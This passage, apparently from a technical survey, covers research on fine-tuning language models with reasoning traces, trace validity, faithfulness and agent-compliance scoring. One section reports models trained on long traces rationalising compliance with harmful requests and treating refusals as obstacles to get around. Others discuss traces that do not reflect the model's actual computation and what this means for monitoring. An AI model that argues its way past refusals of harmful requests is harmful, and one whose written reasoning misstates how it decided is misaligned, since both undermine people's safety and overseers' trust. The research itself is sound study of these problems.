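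Ye and colleagues argue that the student already has the necessary knowledge from pretraining, and that the traces show it how to use that knowledge. As evidence, they trained an older Qwen model of the same size and design on the same 817 examples, and it reached only 10.0% on the AIME. The newer model's pretraining included more and better mathematical text. These results fit Gudibande and colleagues' view that the base model limits the student's performance, but they also show that a capable base model can gain a lot from a few good traces.

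### Damaging the traces on purpose

About half of the s1 traces ended in a wrong answer. Muennighoff and colleagues kept them to capture the process of reasoning, and the model improved anyway. Li and colleagues investigated this more systematically. They took 4,618 correct mathematics traces from QwQ, another open reasoning model, damaged them in different ways, and trained a new copy of the student on each version. They averaged each copy's scores over four mathematics tests.

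| Traces used for training | Average | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7% | 16.7% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% | 40.0% |
| Traces that end in a wrong answer | 63.1% | 30.0% |
| 70% of digits randomised | 62.0% | 30.0% |
| All digits randomised | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| Sentences with words like "wait" removed | 63.0% | 33.3% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% | 23.3% |
| All thinking steps deleted, final solution kept | 49.5% | 13.3% |
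| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% | 10.0% |

Wrong answers and wrong numbers in the traces removed less than half of the benefit of training. Shuffling the steps removed all of it, and deleting or replacing steps left the model worse than it was before training. Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and that the content of its individual steps has little effect.

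The collapse to 2.7% shows that this conclusion has a limit, which digit frequencies may explain. When 70% of digits are randomised, the right digit still appears 37% of the time, because 30% are untouched and another 7% are right by luck. Each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time, so a student that learns these frequencies will still assign the right digit the highest probability. When every digit is random, all ten are equally likely, and the student learns to write numbers without regard to the calculation.

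A trace with a wrong answer may also be mostly correct, since one mistake in several thousand tokens can change the result. Training on flawed solutions did far more damage when Misra and colleagues planted a mistake in every one. Their solutions were short, so they contained less correct reasoning to learn from, and their model was about thirty times smaller, so it had less mathematical ability to begin with.

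Small differences in the table mean little. Removing 20% of the "wait" sentences gave a lower average (62.3%) than removing 50% (65.9%), which is hard to explain except as chance variation. Deleting or replacing all the steps lowered scores by much more than this 3.6-point difference.

Students trained on damaged structure copied the outward signs of careful reasoning. After training on shuffled steps, over 92% of responses began with a phrase like "Alternatively" or "Wait", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. The students also referred to earlier calculations they had never made. Deleting steps made responses shorter, which could explain part of the drop in performance, but replacing steps kept the traces long and hurt performance even more. Researchers have also shuffled and swapped traces in synthetic problems, where a program can check each step.

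### Why the detours matter

A polished solution leaves out the failed attempts. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, a model that imitates only such solutions doesn't learn to escape dead ends efficiently.

In this setting, reasoning means finding a route on a map. The route leads to a fork with W branches, only one of which ends at the target. Each branch is a chain of K links, and each link has L parallel paths between the same two points. The model chooses each move based only on its previous move. Before fine-tuning, it picks at random from all the paths at each point, including the one it came by.

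The demonstrations show shortest routes, so they never enter a wrong branch and never move back towards the fork. A model trained on them learns to keep going forward once it is facing forward. Nothing changes its behaviour on the way back, where it still chooses at random. To get back through one link, it has to cross the link and then leave it, and the probability of both is

L/(L + 1) × 1/(L + 1) = L/(L + 1)².

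If either choice is wrong, the model turns around. It has learned to always continue forward, so it then goes all the way back to the dead end. To escape, it must get through all K links without a mistake. With five parallel paths in each link, it escapes a three-link branch about once in 373 attempts and a 15-link branch about once in seven trillion.

A model trained by reinforcement learning does much better. It gets a reward for reaching the target and a small penalty for every step. Its own attempts often run into dead ends, and it learns to keep going back once it has turned back, so its search time grows only in proportion to W × K. In a simulation with 15 branches of 15 links and five parallel paths per link, the search took about 900 steps. The model would have needed about 50,000 steps before any fine-tuning, according to a standard formula for random walks. Imitating the shortest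 routes therefore makes the model far worse at this search than it was before fine-tuning.

The demonstrations are at fault, because imitation can also teach efficient backtracking. Wei and Kim prove that if the original model is fine-tuned on the reinforcement-learning model's routes, including the wrong turns, its search time also grows only in proportion to W × K.

This fits Li and colleagues' finding that a student trained only on correct final solutions, with all the thinking steps deleted, did worse than the original model. They also trained a student on short ready-made solutions, and its score on competition problems fell from 84.8% to 70.4%. Training on QwQ's long traces instead raised the score from 84.8% to 89.2%. But unlike the model in the theorem, a real language model can read everything it has written so far, including which approaches have failed, so it doesn't depend on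 luck to leave a dead end. Even in the simplified setting, a program that stops the model from repeating a move cuts the search from exponential time to about W × K × L steps. The theorem explains how polished demonstrations can do harm, but it doesn't predict how much they will harm a language model.

### Does imitation only memorise?

Many researchers have drawn a broader conclusion against imitation from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, a 2025 paper on supervised fine-tuning (SFT) by Chu, Zhai and colleagues. The team trained a model under one rule and tested it under a different rule, which the prompt stated. In a card game where the model had to combine four cards to make 24, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right".

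| Score under the new rule | Starting point | After more imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, shown in pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, shown in pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

If every demonstration applied a shop's 30-day limit and the shop then changed it to 14 days, a model fine-tuned on those demonstrations might keep using 30 even with the new policy in its prompt. That would be a serious problem for the shop. Chu and colleagues still had to fine-tune their model on demonstrations before reinforcement learning, because it needed a stable output format.

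In April 2026, Ren, Wang and colleagues challenged the general claim in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They point out that Chu and colleagues did not use long reasoning traces, and that other studies trained too briefly or used weak models. They fine-tuned a pretrained model with 14 billion parameters on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long traces, then tested it on other subjects.

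After one pass through the data, the model showed the familiar pattern: mathematics improved a lot, while other skills improved little or got worse. After eight passes, most of the other scores had recovered and risen above their starting point. The model's responses became very long at first, as it tried unproductive approaches, and then shorter as it improved. A developer who stopped early would have concluded that imitation doesn't generalise. Repetition mattered more than variety here, since eight passes through 2,500 examples worked better than one pass through 20,000, with the same number of training updates.

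They also compared different kinds of demonstrations:

| Training data | AIME 2024 | Programming | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% |
| Mathematics with long traces | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| The same, with the thinking removed | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| The same problems, with short human-written solutions | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% |
| Long traces from a number game | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% |

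When the thinking was removed, the student lost nearly all of its gain on the AIME, as in Li and colleagues' deletion experiment, though here it still ended slightly above its starting point. More surprisingly, traces from the number game improved the student's programming and science. The player combines given numbers to reach a target, which takes a lot of trial and error but only basic arithmetic. The traces presumably helped because searching, checking and going back are useful in programming and science too.

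How much the traces helped depended on the student model's ability. A model with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or got worse on every test after training on the same mathematics traces. It kept writing very long responses, so it seems to have copied the length of the reasoning without the skill, much as Gudibande and colleagues' student models copied ChatGPT's style. Size alone wasn't enough, since training on the number-game traces barely improved an older 20-billion-parameter model's mathematics.

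The persistence that students learned from long traces also made them comply more often with a set of harmful requests. Ren and colleagues found that the trained models often started with a warning, then justified helping, for example by deciding that the request was "for educational purposes". Such rationalising appeared in 67.3% of responses after training with long traces, 31.0% after training on the same problems without the thinking, and 6.3% before training. The researchers suspect that the models had learned to treat a refusal as an obstacle to get around.

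The two studies conflict less than you would expect from their titles. Ren and colleagues show that long traces can teach habits of reasoning that carry over to new subjects. They did not test whether a student follows the prompt when it gives a different rule from the demonstrations. Chu and colleagues found the largest failures there. A developer who demonstrates a refund procedure should care both whether the reasoning carries over and whether the model follows a changed rule, and the evidence that imitation teaches a model to follow a changed rule is much weaker.

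Ren and colleagues also trained the same base model with reinforcement learning, using the same problems and number of updates. Imitation did better on all five reasoning tests. They don't claim imitation is better in general, because the two methods used different amounts of compute and reinforcement learning depends heavily on how the developer designs the reward. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that handle images and text, still finds that reinforcement learning generalises better. But it looks for the reason in the training data and tries to narrow the gap by filtering the demonstrations.

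Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, give the two methods different jobs. Demonstrations introduce the basic steps, and reinforcement learning teaches the model to use them in new combinations. Suppose a useful step appears in a share p of the model's attempts. If attempts with the step succeed more often by a margin Δ, and s is the overall success rate, then the step's share among successful attempts is higher than p by

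p(1 − p)Δ / s.

If a reasoning step appears in 10% of a model's attempts, and attempts succeed 60% of the time with it and 20% without it, the overall success rate is 24%. The step then appears in 25% of successful attempts, so rewarding success makes it more common. But if the step never appears, rewarding success can't make it more common, so a demonstration has to introduce it first.

Kong and colleagues ran experiments with short programs that transform text. The model handled new combinations of operations best when the demonstrations covered every basic operation and it then used reinforcement learning to practise combinations missing from the demonstrations. When they left an operation out of reinforcement learning, practising it alone afterwards was not enough, and the model had to practise it together with other operations.

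### Small imitated models and current ones

DeepSeek's distilled student, also with 32 billion parameters, reached 72.6% on the 2024 AIME after training on 800,000 examples. R1 reached 79.8%. The student scored well above s1 and LIMO, so more examples can help after the first thousand. Ren and colleagues' student reached 66.0% with fewer than half as many parameters and about 20,000 traces, but it started from a newer base model.

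With these scores, small models trained by imitation matched or beat o1-preview on school mathematics in early 2025. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than any of these, and competitions like the AIME are no longer a serious test for them. Training a small model to imitate a particular way of working still takes little compute. The s1 training run, for example, took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors.

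## Checking whether a trained model follows the steps it was shown

No program can reliably check the thousands of tokens of ordinary English in a trace from DeepSeek-R1 or one of its students. People can mark the wrong steps, but DeepMind's annotators often disagreed even about school mathematics. To count trace errors exactly, researchers need artificial problems whose every step a program can check. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues trained small models on such problems and checked every trace the models wrote (*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, 2026). The problems came from iGSM, which Ye, Xu and colleagues introduced in *Physics of Language Models* (2024) to generate synthetic word problems in the style of GSM8K.

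### How many organs does a salt marsh have?

One iGSM problem gives four facts in random order:

- Each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the gut).
- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea.
- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees.
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.

The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. To keep numbers small, iGSM uses only the remainder after dividing by 23. The correct trace has five steps:

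| Quantity | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Ilea per manatee | w = 18 |
| Manatees per marsh | A = 3 + w = 21 |
| Salivary glands per manatee | Q = A = 21 |
| Organs per manatee | m = Q + w = 39, remainder 16 |
| Organs per marsh | z = A × m = 336, remainder 14 |

The walruses are irrelevant. The problem never mentions the number of organs per manatee, so the model has to learn that ilea and salivary glands are both organs and add them up. The generator keeps a record of which quantities each one depends on, and a program uses that record to make four checks:

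1. The trace defines every symbol before using it.
2. Each step uses exactly the quantities it should.
3. The arithmetic is right.
4. The trace ends by defining the quantity in the question.

A trace that passes all four checks is valid. Writing 21 × 16 = 15 fails the third check. Writing m = A + w fails the second, even though A and Q are both 21, because the number of manatees in a marsh is not the number of glands in a manatee.

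The one gap in the checks is that they don't test how a step combines its inputs. A trace can therefore multiply the wrong pairs of numbers and reach a wrong answer but still pass. This happened on 124 of 4,096 problems that needed 20 operations.

### Valid examples, invalid output

Puduppully and colleagues trained a model with 124 million parameters from scratch on about 51 million problems, each with a valid trace and no unnecessary steps. The problems needed up to 15 operations (the manatee problem needs five). The model answered 100% of new problems in this range correctly, rounded to the nearest tenth of a percent. As problems got longer than this, its traces got worse faster than its answers did.

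| Operations | Right answers | Right answers with an invalid trace | Share of those invalid traces with no error in syntax or arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% | 95.0% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% | 78.1% |
| 22 | 67.8% | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% | 51.2% |

At the hardest level, about half of the invalid traces that reached right answers were well formed and contained only true equations (last column). A reader who skimmed one of these traces to see if it looked right would miss the mistake, because finding it requires comparing the trace with the problem.

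In most of these cases, the answer was still right by coincidence. At the hardest level, 377 traces with right answers used the wrong quantity somewhere. In 234 of them, the step still gave the right value, usually because the wrong and right quantities were equal. In another 119, a later step multiplied the wrong value by zero.

iGSM makes such coincidences likely. It has only 23 possible numbers, and zeros are so common that a program that always answered 0 would score about 15%. Wei and colleagues found such luck to be rare in ordinary school mathematics, so the figure of 31.6% says little about how often other tasks will hide a faulty trace.

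The pattern seems reliable. A second run of the same training got only 47.3% of the hardest problems right, but the share of right answers with invalid traces was again 32%. Training for twice as long reduced that share only to 29%. Valid traces were still much more likely to lead to the right answer: at the hardest level, 94% of them did, compared with 32% of invalid ones.

### Training on swapped and shuffled traces

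The researchers then altered the training traces to find out what the model needed from them. For one model, they paired each problem and its correct answer with a trace from an unrelated problem. For others, they randomly shuffled all the tokens in the opening sentences of each trace and left the later sentences intact. They also trained a model on answers alone. The table shows each model's share of correct answers.

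| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Everything shuffled | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

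Only the first of these models ever wrote a valid trace. When asked about a shark's bones, the model trained on swapped traces wrote three lines about canned peas and canned broth, but still gave the right answer, 11.

The model with swapped traces solved 82% of familiar problems, while the model that wrote no trace solved 88%, so the irrelevant traces did not help. Most of the familiar test problems were short, and a small network can solve short problems without writing out steps. The model with swapped traces solved nearly every problem of up to four operations, but only 30% of those with eleven. On problems longer than its training examples, it did little better than always answering 0.

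The shuffled traces did help. With 30% of sentences shuffled, the model got three times as many 15-operation problems right as the model without traces. With 10% shuffled, it matched the model trained on valid traces at every level. The opening steps of a trace are usually simple, like the 18 ilea, so the model could presumably work them out internally and use the remaining steps as normal. The checker rejects every trace with a scrambled opening because the opening doesn't define its symbols properly, so a model could produce no valid traces here even if much of its working was sound.

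This agrees with what Li, Cao and colleagues found when they damaged a reasoning model's traces. The student tolerated many local errors but not the loss of the overall structure. An earlier experiment with mazes is harder to explain. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to write out a log of A*, a standard search algorithm, before giving a path through a maze. A model trained on answers alone solved 10.0% of new mazes, one trained with correct logs solved 79.9%, and one trained with logs from unrelated mazes solved 83.3%. On mazes of another type, the model trained with unrelated logs solved 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for the model trained with correct logs.

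Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the two tasks differ in how much step-by-step calculation they need. All the mazes had the same 30 × 30 grid, whereas a longer iGSM problem has more operations that depend on earlier ones. They think the content of the trace starts to matter once this chain of operations is too long for the network to complete internally. This might explain why swapped traces fail in iGSM, but not why they help so much in mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues suspect that consistency matters more than meaning. Accuracy fell when they swapped only a few of the logs, and recovered as the share swapped approached 100%.

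Rewarding correct paths after the imitation stage raised one model's accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths with a valid log fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the other model, accuracy rose from 79.9% to 89.6% and the share of correct paths with a valid log stayed at 97–98%. Outcome feedback therefore does not reliably repair a procedure that the model has learned imperfectly.

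### A more positive reading of iGSM

Ye and colleagues (not the team behind LIMO) had concluded from the same benchmark that small models learn to reason and plan. Their model also trained on problems of up to 15 operations, and it solved 76.8% of problems with 23 operations. They argued that it must have learned a skill rather than a set of templates, because it had never seen a solution that long. They counted a solution only if every step was right, so their score could not show whether the model also produced right answers with invalid traces. Puduppully and colleagues' main model scored only 39.7% by the same standard, and they do not explain the gap.

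The model almost never calculated irrelevant quantities, which suggests that it planned its solution by identifying what the question required before it began to write. Ye and colleagues tested this by probing, in which researchers train a simple classifier to read information from a network's internal state. Before the model had written any of its solution, the classifier could predict whether a quantity was necessary with 95% to nearly 100% accuracy, depending on the length of the problem. The internal state also contained information about how quantities depended on each other, even when the question didn't involve them.

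Puduppully and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for the short solutions. The training traces were all as short as possible, so the model may just have imitated them. When they trained a model on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem, only 40% of the traces it generated for 15-operation problems had no unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the original model.

The training questions also all asked about the last quantity in the chain, the one that nothing else depends on. A model that worked towards the end of the chain would therefore appear to select what the question needed. To test for this, the researchers kept the same facts and asked about a different quantity. When the question is about a manatee's salivary glands, the model tends to go on to calculate the marsh's organs, though it still leaves out the walruses. In problems with many extra facts, the share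 of correct answers that included unnecessary steps rose from 1.3% to 9.6%.

Some of the apparent planning was therefore habit. But even after the question changed, about 90% of the correctly answered problems had no unnecessary steps, so the question must have guided most of the selection. Ye and colleagues had also seen the extra steps. In most cases, their probes showed that the network's internal state already represented the extra quantity as necessary before the network wrote it down, which the trace alone could not show.

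### Validity and faithfulness

A trace is valid if its steps correctly derive the answer from the problem. It is faithful if it reflects the computation that actually produced the answer. A model that handles refund requests might decide by the tone of the letter and then write a correct four-step justification. That trace would be valid but not faithful. If the model instead miscounts 43 days as 12 and writes "12 days", the trace is faithful but not valid. A program can test validity by comparing the trace with the problem. To test faithfulness, researchers have to look inside the network or change the trace and see whether the answer changes.

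Puduppully and colleagues measured only validity, and they draw narrow conclusions. They say that an invalid trace doesn't prove the absence of useful reasoning inside the network, and they don't dispute that reading traces can help people monitor AI systems. They also warn against applying their numbers to the largest models, whose traces they think researchers must test directly. Their main point is that validity declined on unfamiliar problems even though every training trace was valid and nothing in the training rewarded concealment. They call validity a prerequisite for accepting a trace as an account of how the model reached its answer. That claim is a little too strong, because a trace that accurately records a mistaken calculation is also invalid.

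Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, studied the timing aspect of faithfulness. After each reasoning step in nine open models, they estimated from the internal state whether the model had settled on the correct answer, and compared this with whether the trace had stated that answer yet. The two matched on 61.9% of steps on average, ranging from 4% to 92% depending on the model and task. Of the mismatches they classified, 58.0% were steps that barely changed the internal estimate, typically because the model had already settled on the answer and kept writing. Replacing the text of these steps left accuracy essentially unchanged.

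This measure shows that many written steps come too late to have produced the answer, even if they are sound. It doesn't show that the traces were misleading, because a person who sees the answer at once and then writes out a careful proof would also score badly on it.

### Demonstrating claims that a program can check

If traces in ordinary English are too hard to check, a developer can demonstrate a format that is easy to check. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* calls its version verifiable process supervision and tests it mainly on chess. The researchers built 10,000 demonstrations from positions analysed by Stockfish, a strong chess program. Each demonstration uses fixed wording to describe three candidate moves, covering whether the move captures a piece or gives check, who is ahead and by how much, how play might continue, and the chance of winning. In one example, Black's rook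 takes a pawn, and Black has an 87.03% chance of winning. Each demonstration ends by choosing the move with the highest chance.

Imitating these demonstrations mainly teaches the model where to put each claim. During reinforcement learning, a program finds the claims by their wording and compares them with Stockfish's analysis and the rules of chess. The reward for each attempt is

R = R_format + R_move + λ Σₖ wₖrₖ,

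where the first two terms are for keeping to the format and choosing a good move. Each rₖ is a score from 0 to 1 for one type of claim, wₖ is its weight, and λ sets how much the claims count overall. A claimed chance of winning gets full marks if it is within 0.1 percentage points of Stockfish's figure and none if it is off by 10 or more, with a straight line in between. If the model writes 82% and Stockfish gives 87%, the score is 1 − 4.9/9.9, or about 0.51. As training goes on, the weights shift towards the types of claim that the model still gets wrong.

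The researchers compared this with rewarding only the final move or answer after the same demonstrations. They used an 8-billion-parameter model for chess and a 0.6-billion-parameter model for GSM8K. For GSM8K, the program checked each written calculation and whether the final answer matched the trace.

| Training | Chess: best move found | Chess: move agrees with the model's own estimates | GSM8K: right answers | GSM8K: correct calculations |
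|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 21.2% | 96.1% | 44.6% | 63.8% |
| Then rewards for outcomes | 53.4% | 72.1% | 76.0% | 65.8% |
| Then rewards for outcomes and claims | 53.6% | 97.8% | 76.3% | 90.5% |

Rewarding the claims preserved the demonstrated procedure without reducing accuracy. With outcome rewards alone, the chess model more often picked a move that its own analysis rated lower than another. A second chess model did this, or failed to give usable estimates, in nearly 70% of positions. The models trained on outcomes also analysed fewer distinct moves and sometimes listed the same move twice.

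The demonstrations were essential for the smallest chess model, which has 1.7 billion parameters. It never produced a usable answer when trained with outcome rewards from the start, but it found the best move 51.4% of the time when trained on demonstrations before outcome rewards.

The researchers also tested faithfulness by editing each model's estimated chances of winning so that a different move had the highest estimate. The model trained on claims then changed its final choice in 93.6% of positions, compared with 41.5% for the model trained on outcomes. The first model's choice therefore depended on its estimates. The reward encouraged this, since one of the scored claims was that the chosen move had the highest estimate. It remains unclear whether the estimates themselves came from the continuations the model wrote, which matched Stockfish's only 38% of the time.

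### Scoring what an agent does

For an AI agent that uses software tools, the procedure consists largely of actions, and a log records each one. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) check such logs against rules written in a form of temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events. For example, the rule G(search → F cite) means that every search must eventually be followed by a citation, where G means "always" and F means "eventually". Other rules cover which branch the agent takes, how often it uses a tool and what information it passes on. A grounding rule requires every name or number in the final answer to appear in a tool's output.

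Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score is

C = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all the rules).

Here is how it might work for an agent at the refund desk, with one rule of each of the six kinds that Elkoussy and Perez use in training, and their weights:

| Rule | Weight |
|---|---|
| Issue a refund for the faulty kettle, not a refusal | 2.0 |
| Look up the order number given in the letter | 1.5 |
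| Check date, condition and exceptions, then decide | 4.0 |
| Check exceptions before deciding | 3.0 |
| Check exceptions exactly once | 3.0 |
| Pass on the correct number of days, 43 | 1.0 |

The weights add up to 14.5. If the agent issues the refund before looking up the exceptions, the customer gets the right result, but the agent has broken two rules with a total weight of 7, so it scores 1 − 7/14.5, or 0.52. If it does everything in order but passes on the wrong value of 12 days, it scores 0.93. Exact values have a low weight so that one early arithmetic mistake doesn't ruin the whole score. A high score therefore shows that the agent did the steps in the right order, but not that it did each one correctly.

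In existing models, correct answers and compliance with the prescribed steps don't always go together. On the researchers' benchmark of artificial tool-using tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer 94.4% of the time but kept the full prescribed order in only 15.3% of checks. Qwen3-Next-80B had a higher average compliance score (0.87, against DeepSeek's 0.74) but got only 43.3% of answers right. Some of the violations may have been harmless, such as making several calls at once instead of one after another. The iGSM checker is more lenient about order, accepting any in which each quantity comes after the ones it depends on.

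Elkoussy and Perez then used the score to train a model with 4 billion parameters on 300 tasks. For each task, a script produced a correct trace. The researchers derived the rules from this trace and counted the changes needed to turn the model's sequence of calls into the correct one. They did not train the model to imitate the trace. Compliance made up half of the reward, and the right answer and closeness to the correct trace made up a quarter each.

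On two kinds of procedure not seen in training, accuracy rose by 38 percentage points, from 3 of 39 tasks to 18, and average compliance rose from 0.628 to 0.803. On familiar procedures with new names for the tools, accuracy also rose by 38 points, which suggests that the model had learned more than which names to call. These tests are small and compare the trained model only with the untrained one, so they can't show how much of the gain came from scoring the procedure and how much from rewarding right answers, or whether imitating the 300 correct traces would have worked as well.

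The grounding rule was not part of this training. In a separate test, models had to find functions in public software projects. The two larger models got about half of the answers right, but hardly any of those answers were fully supported by the files the models had opened, probably because they remembered the projects from pretraining. A model can also easily satisfy the rule without doing the task by refusing, since a refusal mentions no names.

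A developer can also apply the rules while the agent is working and block forbidden actions before they happen. When the agent was warned about a blocked action and allowed to try again, compliance rose for five of seven models, in one case from 0.60 to 0.87. A stricter version that ended the run after repeated violations gave three of the seven their worst scores, because they had no chance to recover.

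## Keeping the procedure consistent when examples omit or vary the steps

A shop that wants to teach a model its refund procedure probably has customers' letters and its clerks' replies, but no worked traces showing how the clerks reached them. A reasoning model already writes a trace before it answers, but fine-tuning it on thousands of examples that go straight from letter to reply may teach it to stop reasoning.

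Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, tested this on four open reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 2,674 chemistry questions whose answers included a short explanation but no separate reasoning trace. They then tested the models on 256 new chemistry questions, 256 GSM8K questions and 256 programming problems.

### Two ways to write nothing

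A reasoning model writes an opening marker, its trace, a closing marker and then the answer. An example without a trace can either include both markers with nothing between them or leave the markers out. Developers may never notice this choice, because the model's standard template sets the format automatically. Qwen3-8B's template inserts the empty pair, while the other three models' templates omit it.

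The table shows the results with each model's standard template. A trace counts as complete if it has some content and a proper end, whether or not its steps are correct.

| Model | Chemistry: right answers | Chemistry: complete traces | GSM8K: right answers | GSM8K: complete traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.9% → 54.1% | 73.0% → 0.0% | 95.3% → 79.5% | 98.4% → 60.2% |
| Llama-R1-8B | 32.4% → 54.5% | 57.4% → 0.2% | 85.9% → 69.9% | 93.8% → 58.6% |
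| Nemotron-7B | 34.0% → 53.5% | 73.0% → 0.0% | 94.5% → 92.4% | 100.0% → 99.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 23.8% → 19.9% | 83.6% → 59.2% | 96.5% → 41.4% | 99.6% → 44.9% |

Three of the models almost stopped reasoning about chemistry, yet their chemistry scores rose by about 20 to 25 percentage points. A developer who looked only at those scores would have thought the training had succeeded. After a fifth of the training, Qwen3-8B already wrote complete traces for only about 10% of chemistry questions, and after about a third it wrote none.

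Most of the damage was in mathematics, which the training data did not cover. When Qwen3-8B still wrote a complete trace for a GSM8K problem, its answer was right 98% of the time. Twist and colleagues conclude that the models reasoned less often but had not become worse at it.

The figures also suggest which failures lowered accuracy most. All of Olmo-3-7B's right answers on GSM8K came from complete traces, so the 55% of responses that broke off mid-trace scored nothing. Qwen3-8B left 18% of its traces unfinished and 22% empty. If its unfinished responses also scored nothing, it was right about 93% of the time when it left the trace empty, and most of its lost accuracy came from the unfinished traces.

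Neither format kept reasoning traces complete in every model. Including the empty markers raised Llama-R1-8B's share of complete chemistry traces from almost zero to 71%. Omitting them worked better for Qwen3-8B, keeping 96% of its GSM8K traces complete instead of 60%. Reasoning also disappeared in a 14-billion-parameter model, and after training on mathematics or programming instead of chemistry. The loss was often greatest in the subject of the training data.

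### Leaving the empty trace out of the loss

The simplest remedy is loss masking, in which the developer leaves chosen tokens out of the training loss. The loss becomes

−Σₜ mₜ log p(wₜ | x, w₁ … wₜ₋₁),

where mₜ is 1 for tokens that count and 0 for the rest. Suppose an example consists of the kettle letter, an empty pair of markers and the word "Refund". With mₜ set to 0 for the markers, training still makes "Refund" more likely, but it no longer rewards the model for closing its trace immediately.

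Twist and colleagues compared masking with adding traces from a teacher model, GPT-5-mini. They gave it each question with the correct answer and asked for a concise summary of the reasoning. It failed to produce a usable trace for about a tenth of the questions after two tries, so those examples had none. Each cell below gives the share of chemistry answers that were correct, followed by the share of traces that were complete.

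| Model | Standard template | Empty trace masked | Teacher's traces added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.1% / 0.0% | 42.8% / 81.4% | 50.8% / 99.2% |
| Llama-R1-8B | 54.5% / 0.2% | 41.8% / 61.7% | 55.3% / 98.2% |
| Nemotron-7B | 53.5% / 0.0% | 44.3% / 75.4% | 44.7% / 97.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 19.9% / 59.2% | 20.7% / 61.9% | 10.9% / 23.6% |

Masking preserved much of the reasoning but lowered chemistry accuracy by about ten points in three of the models, possibly because a model trained with masking learns to answer after an empty trace but in use answers after a full one. Masking helped in other subjects, and Qwen3-8B scored 96.5% on GSM8K with it, compared with 79.5% without. A shop that cares only about refund decisions might still prefer the model trained without masking, but that model no longer reasons, so nobody could check whether it considered the exceptions.

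The teacher's traces worked best for Qwen3-8B and Llama-R1-8B and worst for Olmo-3-7B, whose GSM8K score fell to 21.1%. Olmo-3-7B usually stopped mid-trace, long before the length limit, although every teacher trace ended properly. The researchers suspect a conflict with the model's earlier reinforcement learning but did not test this.

### Marking attempts and outcomes

Developers who do have traces must decide how to lay them out. Sarwar, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Thoughts for Improved Reasoning and Context Pruning*, fine-tuned two models on a million mathematics traces, once as free-flowing text and once with tags that divide each trace into attempts and outcomes. A program started a new attempt wherever the text had a phrase like "Wait" or "Hmm", and another language model summarized each attempt in a short outcome. In a refund trace, an attempt might count the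 days, recheck the length of May and count again, and its outcome would be "43 days, too late."

The tagged traces raised the average score on seven mathematics tests from 71.0% to 73.6% for one model (a relative gain of 3.66%) and from 63.6% to 68.7% for the other (8.08%). The larger gain is less reliable because most of it came from two small tests from school competitions. On the other five tests, that model's average rose by only 0.7 points.

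Tagged traces are also longer, which lets the model do more computation. To test whether this explained the gain, Sarwar and colleagues replaced every outcome with the same number of meaningless tokens. The first model then averaged 72.2%, so nearly half of its improvement did not depend on the outcomes' content. The tags were still there, and may have helped by showing where one step ended and the next began.

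Outcomes also make it possible to delete an attempt once the model has summed it up, which saves about 85% of the trace's memory. But deletion lowered the first model's average from 73.6% to 67.2%. The researchers partly blame the crude way they divided the traces. If a division falls in the middle of a step, the outcome sums up only part of that step, and the model has nothing else to continue from.

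### Traces that lose their beginning or end

Training software cuts off traces at a length limit, typically 16,000 or 32,000 tokens for long traces. Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, investigated which parts of a trace can be removed without making it much less useful for training. They fine-tuned models on whole traces and on versions that kept only some of the steps, treating each block of text between blank lines as a step. The table gives the average score on the 2024 AIME, a broader mathematics test and graduate-level science questions.

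| Part of each trace kept | 32 billion parameters, 1,000 traces | 8 billion, 100,000 traces | 4 billion, 100,000 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 73.5% | 65.8% | 59.0% |
| Beginning and end | 75.2% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| Beginning only | 73.7% | 62.2% | 58.2% |
| End only | 71.8% | 59.9% | 52.7% |

Removing the middle of the traces, about a fifth of all the tokens, did no harm and may have helped. Keeping only the beginning or only the end usually made the model worse. The comparison is slightly unfair to the whole traces in the first column, because the software cut them off at 20,000 tokens and some lost their endings.

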